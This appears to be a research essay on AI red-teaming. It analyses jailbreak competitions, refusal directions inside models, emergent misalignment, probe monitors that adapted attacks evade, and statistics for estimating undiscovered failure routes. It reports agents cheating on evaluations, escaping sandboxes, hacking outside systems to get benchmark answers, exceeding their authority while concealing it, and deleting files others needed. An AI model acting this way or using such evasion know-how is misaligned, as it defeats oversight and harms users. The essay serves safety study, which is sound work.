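Counting each attacker once per tactic would remove the effect of one person repeating an attack. But attackers who used the same tactic may not have found it independently, since they may have read the same forum or research paper. Dziemian and colleagues suggest familiarity with known techniques as one possible reason participants converged on similar attacks. In that case, a high count for a tactic would reflect how well known it is, and not necessarily how easily the model fails when it is used.

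### Attacks that work on several models

Gray Swan's researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

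One explanation is that safety training removes failures without adding many new ones. Most of the attacks that work on a well-trained model would then also work on a weaker one. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

Selection could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose each attack has some strength and each model some resistance, and an attack usually works if its strength exceeds the model's resistance. The attacks that beat the most resistant model would then be the strongest, and they would work on nearly every model even if all 44 relied on different weaknesses. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would raise the transfer rates further.

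High transfer between models means that a developer can learn something from failures found in other companies' models, particularly models that are harder to break. It does not show that there is only one route to failure, because a thousand unrelated tricks could all transfer between two models trained on similar data.

An earlier and larger competition showed a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about 1.8 million attempts by nearly 2,000 people, with more than 62,000 successes against 22 models. Attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer. Most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one scenario, but one template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. That template may still account for few of the successes if, for example, 50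 other templates also work in those scenarios.

The competition's researchers also mapped attacks to group them by similarity. When they enlarged a cluster for one scenario, they saw smaller clusters within it that used different strategies.

### What happens after one route is closed

Suppose a route accounts for a share $s$ of successful attacks, and the developer closes it. If a fraction $m$ of the attackers who would have used it succeed by another route, the total falls by

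$$s\,(1 - m).$$

When failures are accidental, $m$ is usually close to zero, because ordinary users have no reason to look for another way to make the model fail. If every attacker has a second method ready, $m$ is close to one, and closing even a dominant route makes little difference.

Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of a repair. If the repair halves an attacker's success rate from 4% to 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls only from 98% to 87%. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a single attack from the researchers' selected set broke most models' rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks, the figure approached 100% for most models.

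Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 attacks, of which 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure is higher partly because about 13% of the attacks came from successes against that model. More importantly, nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% measures only how many old attacks still worked. A crowd attacking the new model directly would look for others. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt can often defeat a defence that had blocked every attack in its tests.

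#### Telling agents not to cheat

The clearest before-and-after data come from agents that cheat without any attacker involved. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 security puzzles, which required agents to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a simulated system. The agents could cheat by searching the web for published solutions or by probing the test software for the answer. The researchers ran each model with no instruction about cheating, with a plain prohibition, and with a detailed prohibition that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

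Without a prohibition, the models tried to cheat in 167 of 506 runs (33.0%). The plain prohibition lowered this rate to 18.6%, and the detailed one lowered it to 8.5% (43 of 506 runs). With the detailed prohibition, successful runs that involved cheating fell from 78 to 11, while honest successes rose from 132 to 174. Many models that stopped cheating therefore solved the puzzle as intended.

The cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test software. Kouremetis and colleagues take this as a sign that prohibitions redirect the tendency to cheat rather than remove it. However, the mix can change without any model switching methods, if the prohibition stops a larger share of searches than of probes. Suppose 130 of the original 167 attempts were web searches and 37 were probes. If the detailed prohibition stopped 90% of the searches and 20% of the probes, 13 searches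 and about 30 probes would remain. Probing would rise from 22% to 70% of the cheating, even though the number of probes fell. Showing that models switched would require either more probes than before or runs in which a model rejected a search and then turned to probing.

Both prohibitions also covered both kinds of cheating, so the experiment did not show what happens when only one route is closed. Disconnecting the agents from the internet would be a cleaner test, because it would remove web searches without telling the agents anything about probes. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants detectable shortcuts in coding and terminal tasks and varies how much he reveals about them in the prompt, to learn whether a prohibition also works against shortcuts not named in it.

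The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how many of the 23 puzzles each of five models tried to cheat on.

| Model | No prohibition | Plain prohibition | Detailed prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | no valid run | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One instruction removed all the cheating the test could detect in Claude Opus 4.8 but hardly changed how much Grok 4.20 cheated. Gemini 3 Flash's cheating more than doubled under the plain prohibition, then disappeared under the detailed one. With one run per puzzle, a difference of one or two puzzles could be chance, but these changes are much larger. Grouping routes by the repair that removes them puts Claude Opus 4.8's cheating here in one route and at least some of Grok 4.20's in another.

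### Different models cheat in different ways

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in similar tests every model tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, often by several methods and sometimes by more than one in a single run. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The mix of methods varied more than the rates. OpenAI's models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet, while Anthropic's tended to bypass the restrictions of the *sandbox*, the closed environment in which they were supposed to work. The most common way of cheating on these tests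 therefore differed between the two developers. The institute concludes that the details of a model's training strongly influence how it cheats.

CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, separates cheating by finding the solution somewhere from cheating by exploiting how the test awards marks. Kouremetis and colleagues also use two groups, but sort by where the agent looked. If the agent reads the answer from a file in the test software, they class the run as a probe. CAISI would probably group it with web searches, as a case of finding the solution.

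The measured amount of cheating also depends on the audit. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs without a prohibition, while an earlier audit they cite found it in 3.4% on the same set of puzzles. They attribute the gap partly to a broader definition of cheating and partly to prohibitions that other tests may already include. If an audit misses one kind of cheating more often than another, it will misreport each kind's share of the cheating as well as the total.

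#### One average over 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is its average cheating rate across the scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

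A model's average cheating rate limits how concentrated its cheating can be, because no scenario can have a rate above 100%. If the average is $c$, the rates for the 25 scenarios add up to $25c$, so no scenario can account for more than $1/(25c)$ of the cheating. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, $25c$ is 15.7, so the limit is about 6.4%.

| Model | Average cheating rate | Smallest possible number of scenarios with cheating | Largest possible share for one scenario |
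|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 | 6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash must therefore have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. If routes are grouped by scenario and all scenarios are equally common, its effective number of routes is at least 15.7. GPT-6.2 Astra's average could come from a single scenario in which the model cheats 20% of the time, or from a cheating rate of 0.8% in every scenario.

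Even separate rates for each scenario might not show whether the best models fail in one main way or many. If each scenario had four variants, there would be 500 runs per model, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in about four of them. Four failures in the same scenario would suggest that it was the dominant one, but if they were all in different scenarios, a tester could not tell whether there were 5 routes or 25. The tester would need thousands of runs to learn how GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating is distributed.

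Gemini 3.8 Flash may also cheat in all 16 or more scenarios because of a single tendency, such as doing whatever raises its score. If so, grouping its cheating by cause instead of by scenario could show one dominant route, even though no scenario accounts for more than 6% of the cheating.

### Incidents outside the planned test

In several incidents, agents went outside their test environments with what seem to be similar goals but different methods. In one, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. In another, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to get the solution to a benchmark.

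Both agents were trying to obtain the answer to a test. The incidents therefore form one route when grouped by aim, and training an agent to give up on a task it cannot solve honestly might help with both. They are separate routes when grouped by the weakness that gave the agent access, since securing AISI's systems would not have protected Hugging Face. The two cases do not show that most such incidents share this aim. Models spend much of their time under close observation trying to pass tests, so people are most likely to notice and report what they do in that setting. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports further AISI tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real people and organisations.

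*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against the user's intentions. In 25 of them (57%), the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. That percentage can't be generalised to all agent misbehaviour because of how the cases were selected. Eighteen came from the compilers' own tests, where they picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share reflects how much detail it published and is weak evidence of how often its models misbehave.

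The list can still show that a route exists. For example, 13 of the cases involve Claude Mythos Preview, and each describes something the model did at least once. But the compilers included public cases only if enough detail was available, and they acknowledge that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. A kind of misbehaviour that is hard to notice could be common and still be absent from the list.

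#### Complaints from users

User reports come closer to ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, mainly from software developers' bug reports and online forums. A language model sorted them into categories. The largest, at 43.4% of the reports, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than the user asked. Reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan tests for, makes up 6.0%.

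The second-largest category (43.1%) is "other misalignment". It is a catch-all, so its 1,555 reports could have one unrecognised cause or hundreds. The effective number of routes is 4.4 if this category counts as one route, and would be 7.8 if each report in it had its own cause. These figures are calculated from labels because a report can have several labels.

The shares may also differ for severe failures. The classifier rated only 121 reports (3.4%) as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. The 622 reports of destructive actions could include all of these severe reports or none of them. Overeagerness could therefore be the most common complaint overall and still account for few of the severe reports.

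Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to report some kinds of misbehaviour than others. A developer notices a deleted folder at once but may never discover that an agent faked a test result. The published set also leaves out reports that the classifier was less sure about, which favours categories that are easy to recognise.

### Which records allow shares to be calculated

Only three of these records assign a large number of failures to several groups and give the total for each group. The formula for the effective number of routes requires each failure to be in exactly one group, which isn't the case in any of the three. The last two columns of the table therefore count each label as a separate failure.

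| Record | Failures | Groups | Failures that include the largest group | Largest group's share of labels | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 185 | 9 | 57% | 32% | 5.2 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 8,648 | 27 | 56% | 13% | 14 |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 | 13 | 43% | 32% | 4.4 |

In each record, the largest group appears in roughly half of the failures, and several other groups are also large. This is evidence against a single dominant tactic among the attacks that people tried. It is weaker evidence about the model, since an attacker with many tactics available will often use several at once, whether or not the extra ones help. The effective number is highest in the record with the most groups, 27.

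To estimate each cause's share of the failure *probability*, a tester would need failures from a random sample of ordinary use and a rule, chosen in advance, for assigning one main cause to each failure. Williams and colleagues' method of replaying old conversations through a new model could supply this sample. If the model failed once in 10,000 conversations, replaying a million would give about 100 failures, enough to estimate a share near one half to within about 10 percentage points. For a model that failed once in a million, the same precision would require about 100 million conversations.

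## Whether different failures share one internal mechanism

Attack records group failures by what the attacker wrote. If role-play scenes, requests disguised as code and strings of gibberish all weaken the same signal inside the network, they count as one route when grouped by mechanism, and a developer could stop all three by protecting that signal.

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. One can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of change in the numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present in the activations, add more of it or remove it.

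### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The test requests did not overlap with those used to find the direction.

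The effect of removing the direction varied with the model and the system prompt. Of 159 harmful requests in a standard benchmark, Qwen 7B answered 7% before the direction was removed and 79% after. Llama-2 70B went only from 0% to 4% with its usual system prompt, but reached 63% without one. Something in how Llama-2 handles its system prompt therefore still produced refusals after the direction was removed.

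These tests change the model from the inside. Arditi and colleagues also studied a real attack by adding a gibberish suffix to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. The refusal signal fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is direct evidence of how a jailbreak works, but it covers only one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues call their study an existence proof, and they do not know whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

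Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared many kinds of jailbreak on four models. For each of the 12 to 14 kinds that worked best on a model, they computed a vector, the average change it caused in the model's activations. They then subtracted one kind's vector from the activations while the model answered held-out examples of successful jailbreaks of every kind. Whichever kind the vector came from, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working.

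The transfer is striking because the gibberish suffixes look nothing like the role-play prompts. But subtracting these directions may simply push a model towards refusing, whatever made it comply. Ball and colleagues also tested for a specific shared cause, a drop in the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Effective jailbreaks usually lowered this signal, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how often they worked.

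### Cones and categories of refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They looked for *cones*, which contain every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

of $N$ perpendicular directions $b_i$, apart from zero, such that each $r$ in the cone controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone got weaker as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones.

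A cone can come from a single mechanism. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction that lies midway between five perpendicular ones. Each of the five has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with the single direction, and removing any of them would weaken the refusal signal by a fifth. All five would therefore seem to control refusal, even though there is only one mechanism.

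Wollschläger and colleagues found a related problem in practice. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter requirement that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged in every layer. Several directions met it. Each additional direction had less effect on its own, but the effects added up, and in Gemma 2 2B removing four or more together had a larger effect than removing the standard direction. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce this gain.

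This is the best evidence that refusal depends on more than one independent mechanism. The number of independent directions is uncertain, because the search used the same target answers for every direction and may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of answer. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained a suffix to weaken the first of these directions, and it jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Text can therefore affect this direction. But the training also rewarded the suffix when the model agreed to the request, so other directions may have contributed, and a suffix trained to weaken a direction does not show that ordinary failures involve it.

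Some models also seem to have backup components for refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) identified, in each of four models, a set of components that reproduced most or all of the effect of adding the refusal direction. In two of the models, the remaining components could still produce 18% and 35% of the effect.

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. With any one of them added, Gemma refused at least 92% of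 harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, and only the style of the refusals differed.

Removing directions gave different results. The table shows how many harmful requests each model answered after the removal, out of those it had refused before.

| Model | After removing one category's direction | After removing a direction from all 11 categories mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |
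| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |

A simple model could explain this. In it, each category's direction combines a shared part with a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular. If any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one leaves half of the shared signal. Averaging all 11 mostly cancels their separate parts, so removing the average leaves only about 8%. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure when they broke the activations into smaller features. Many categories share a core set of features, and a long tail of other features appears in only one or a few categories. However, the mixed direction drew on every category, so its success does not show that it would work on a twelfth category.

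### What different jailbreaks do to the activations

Directions that control refusal bear only indirectly on how failures happen. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five models. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. On new examples of familiar methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three of the models. The researchers then trained probes with one of the ten most successful methods left out each time. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. One Mistral model was an exception.

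Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, but their probes may have learned to recognise the jailbreak methods themselves. If one method works 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that can only distinguish the two will predict success with 90% accuracy but won't help predict whether a third method succeeds. This would happen even if all three worked through the same mechanism. Using the probes to guide changes to the activations did raise or lower the success rate, so the probes had detected something that affects the outcome, though it may not be what the attacks change.

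*BASIS* (2026) reports much better transfer. Probes trained on Qwen3-8B to detect one kind of prompt injection also separated five other kinds from clean text perfectly. But detecting an injection is easier than predicting whether it will work, and none of the attackers had adapted to the probes.

More recent work separates a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse, which the single-direction account treats as one. A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. *HARC* (2026) measured both signals as a model processed three kinds of attack.

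| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play as an unrestricted AI | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request | Below zero | Active |
| CodeAttack, a request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR is the hardest jailbreak to explain with a single mechanism, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. An earlier study, *JailbreakLens* (2024), found that every jailbreak it tested weakened the components that signal refusal and strengthened those that signal agreement, to varying degrees. The studies measured different things, so they may not contradict each other. But the evidence in the table suggests that protecting only the refusal signal would not stop PAIR.

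### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Developers deliberately train models to refuse. Misbehaviour that nobody trained might be less likely to have a shared mechanism. The best-studied case of such misbehaviour is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects.

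Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code and on bad advice in eight domains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One of its 2.1 million features, which responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found single features with similar effects in four open models. These features raised misalignment to as much as 62%.

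Wang and colleagues singled out ten features, of which the "toxic persona" was the strongest. Different training data activated different mixtures of the ten and led to different misbehaviour. The toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm could produce.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice and looked for components the copies shared. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far they moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five of all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such match would be below one in a thousand. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

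| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

So the top five heads account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two copies and two fifths in the third. The test covered 16 answers to each of nine prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. However, all three copies came from the same model, and all three sets of training data consisted of advice.

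The similarity between models' misalignment directions depends a good deal on the format of their training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions of models trained on different data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, the similarity between medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code was only 0.46.

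Removing one model's misalignment direction from another model can make the second model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

These results are partly compatible with a shared toxic persona. Two models could both strengthen the same feature, but differ in so many others that the shared part is small and their overall directions are nearly perpendicular. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and traces some apparent recoveries to the length of the training answers.

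### A shared last step with separate causes before it

Removing a refusal direction can make a model comply even if its ordinary failures start somewhere else, so this intervention doesn't show what causes those failures. The same doubt applies to the altered models that Angell and colleagues used as proposals. These models reached most of the measurable failures by weakening refusal, but the failures may normally arise in a different way.

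Several studies are consistent with separate causes converging inside the model. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) found that the activations of jailbreak prompts scatter widely in a model's early layers and cluster in deeper ones. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found something similar for planted triggers that all disable refusal. In the lower layers, the similarity between the changes the triggers caused depended on the type of trigger, but from the middle layers on, the changes had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 even across different types.

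Failures to refuse may share only a very small last step. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) split a refusal direction into features and found that only one accounted for its causal effect. That feature produces the first word of the refusal, typically "As". The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers, whose strongest features reflected topic and phrasing. Failures to refuse may therefore have a step in common because refusals have a standard opening, which factual errors may lack.

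To tell one shared cause from several causes with a shared last step, researchers could pair each failing prompt with a nearly identical one that the model refuses. They would copy one internal signal at a time from the refusing run into the failing run and count how many failures become refusals. The two accounts make the same prediction for late signals and different ones for early signals:

| Signal copied from the refusing run | If there is one shared cause | If separate causes share a last step |
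|---|---|---|
| A late refusal signal | Repairs every type of jailbreak | Repairs every type of jailbreak |
| The early signal that jailbreak type A disturbs | Repairs every type of jailbreak | Repairs only type A |

Most of the experiments that support a single direction test something like the first row. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closer to testing the second. It used 128 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt of each pair contained an extra element of a role-play jailbreak, and swapped the outputs of individual components between the two. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from the run without the extra element cut harmful compliance by 55 percentage points. The reverse swap raised it by only 17, so these heads had a large effect but were not enough to cause most of the failures. The study covers only one family of jailbreaks, so it cannot show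 whether other families disturb the same heads. Work by Lee and colleagues, cited in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is another useful starting point because it traced the earlier features that switch on the refusal direction.

Such an experiment would also need a random sample of failures from actual use. Ball and colleagues instead tested 20 examples of each type of jailbreak, regardless of how common it was.

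Accidental failures may come from random sampling rather than from the prompt. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times and complies once, its activations on the prompt are the same every time. The runs diverge only when the model happens to sample an unlikely word.

### A monitor on one internal feature

Probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their growing use as safety monitors. If every failure passed through one feature, a single probe might seem enough to detect them all.

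*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that reads a middle layer of the model. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an attack adapted to the defences. Even the highest-scoring of the 300 was well below the blocking threshold.

A monitor like this can look far more effective than it is because it works best on prompts that the model would mostly refuse anyway. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts are plain and 50 are adapted, and that the model answers 1% of the plain ones and 30% of the adapted ones, producing about 24.5 harmful answers. If the monitor blocks 89% of the plain prompts, regardless of which ones the model would answer, and none of the adapted ones, about 16 harmful answers remain. It has then prevented only 35% of the failures, despite blocking 85% of the harmful prompts.

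A feature that is useful for controlling a model can be poor for monitoring it. The gibberish suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the refusal signal to the level found in harmless requests, so a monitor reading that signal would detect nothing unusual. A monitor that reads only the prompt also cannot distinguish the one accidental failure in 10,000 runs of the same prompt from the 9,999 refusals.

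Monitoring the model as it writes its answer avoids some of these problems. In the *HARC* measurements, the harmfulness and refusal signals both returned strongly once the model had begun to answer DAN and PAIR prompts. This was too late to change what the model wrote, but a separate monitor could still have stopped the output. CodeAttack answers produced more moderate signals that differed from those of both harmless answers and other harmful ones, so a monitor set to catch DAN and PAIR might miss CodeAttack.

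A single feature may be more useful for monitoring a model during training. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, and when a model was trained to cheat on coding tasks, though their standard test showed no misalignment in either case. However, they chose the feature knowing which misbehaviour they were looking for, and the Olmo result suggests that a direction taken from one kind of bad data can be a poor guide to another. A developer can check for this by testing a monitor on whole categories of failure left out of its training, as Kirch and colleagues did with attack methods. If they had split the same examples at random, their probes would have looked much more general than they were.

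## How much a red-teaming effort has left unfound

A red team can estimate how much it has missed by counting the routes it found only once or twice. Ecologists estimate the number of overlooked species in the same way. If many species have turned up only once in their traps, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. Few are likely to be missing once nearly every animal caught belongs to a species that has already turned up many times.

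Suppose a tester collects 200 failures at random from a model's normal use and sorts them into 40 routes. Eighteen of the routes appear once and eight appear twice. The other 14 account for the remaining 166 failures.

### Missing probability and missing routes

Alan Turing devised the first estimate while working on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts. Let $s_i$ be the share of failure probability that belongs to route $i$, and let $n$ be the number of failures in the sample. Route $i$ is absent from the sample with probability $(1-s_i)^n$, so the expected share of the unseen routes is

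$$\sum_i s_i (1-s_i)^n.$$

The expected number of routes that appear exactly once is $\sum_i n s_i (1-s_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing this by $n$ gives almost the expected missing probability, which is the chance that the next failure comes from a route not yet seen. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing probability is therefore $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of routes seen once. In the example, $f_1/n$ is 18/200, so the next failure has about a 9% chance of coming from a new route.

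The *Chao1 estimate*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is for the number of unseen routes. Suppose there are $M$ rare routes, and each turns up $\lambda$ times on average in a sample of this size. About $Me^{-\lambda}$ of them will not appear, $M\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ will appear once and $M\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$ will appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, whatever $M$ and $\lambda$ are. If $f_2$ is the number of routes seen twice, the number unseen is about

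$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{18^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 20.$$

The model then has about 60 routes to failure, and the tester has seen 40 of them. Those 40 routes account for 91% of the failure probability. The roughly 20 unseen routes average about 0.45% each.

Chao1 tends to underestimate the number of routes if some rare routes are much rarer than others. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, therefore treats the resulting coverage as an upper limit. The earlier model with route A and 10,000 equally likely rivals is an extreme case. From 100 failures, Good-Turing would correctly estimate the missing probability at around 90%. But usually no rival would appear twice, so Chao1 would require dividing by zero. A common correction uses $f_1(f_1-1)/[2(f_2+1)]$ instead, which gives about 4,100 unseen routes, less than half the true number.

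Both estimates are also imprecise with 200 failures. Standard approximations give 95% intervals of about 3% to 15% for the missing probability and 7 to 63 for the number of unseen routes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds however failures are divided among routes. With 200 failures, the Good-Turing estimate is guaranteed to be within 36 percentage points of the true missing probability, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to five points takes about 10,000 failures.

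#### When the discovery curve flattens

A *discovery curve* plots the number of routes found against the number of failures examined. If the 20 unseen routes are equally likely, examining another 200 failures should reveal about 12 of them. Finding 18 would take about 520 more failures, including those 200.

A tester who stops when new failure modes become rare may stop too soon. *WM-Cov* (2026), a paper on simulated driving tests, proposes stopping once a recent window of runs has added few new failure modes and little coverage, and the failure probability is known precisely enough. A window containing 20 failures would have a 15% chance of including no new failure mode, even if 20 modes were still unfound.

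A curve can also look nearly complete because the tester compares it with its own endpoint. In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) asked language models the same shopping questions 15 times each. Ten calls typically recovered 93% to 95% of the brands found across 15 calls, but this does not measure how many brands the models could have named. In the 200-failure example, a random two thirds of the failures would contain about 33 of the 40 known routes, or 82%, but only 55% of the estimated 60.

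### Two teams and their overlap

A tester can also compare the findings of two teams, a method called *capture-recapture* because ecologists first used it on marked animals. Suppose one team finds $n_1$ routes, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ routes are on both lists. The second team has rediscovered a fraction $m/n_1$ of the first team's routes. If the teams work independently and every route is equally easy to find, the second team should have found about the same fraction of all the routes, so the total is about $n_1 n_2/m$. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's version, which works better with small numbers:

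$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1.$$

If the teams find 30 and 24 routes with 12 in common, the estimate is about 59. Together they have found 42.

The estimate is too low when some routes are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy routes and 80 hard ones, and each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding any given easy route and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team finds about 26 routes, and about 17 are on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 40. The teams have found 35 routes between them and would conclude that they had nearly finished, although 65 remain. The estimate is also too low when the teams have read the same research papers, because their lists then overlap for a reason unrelated to the number of routes.

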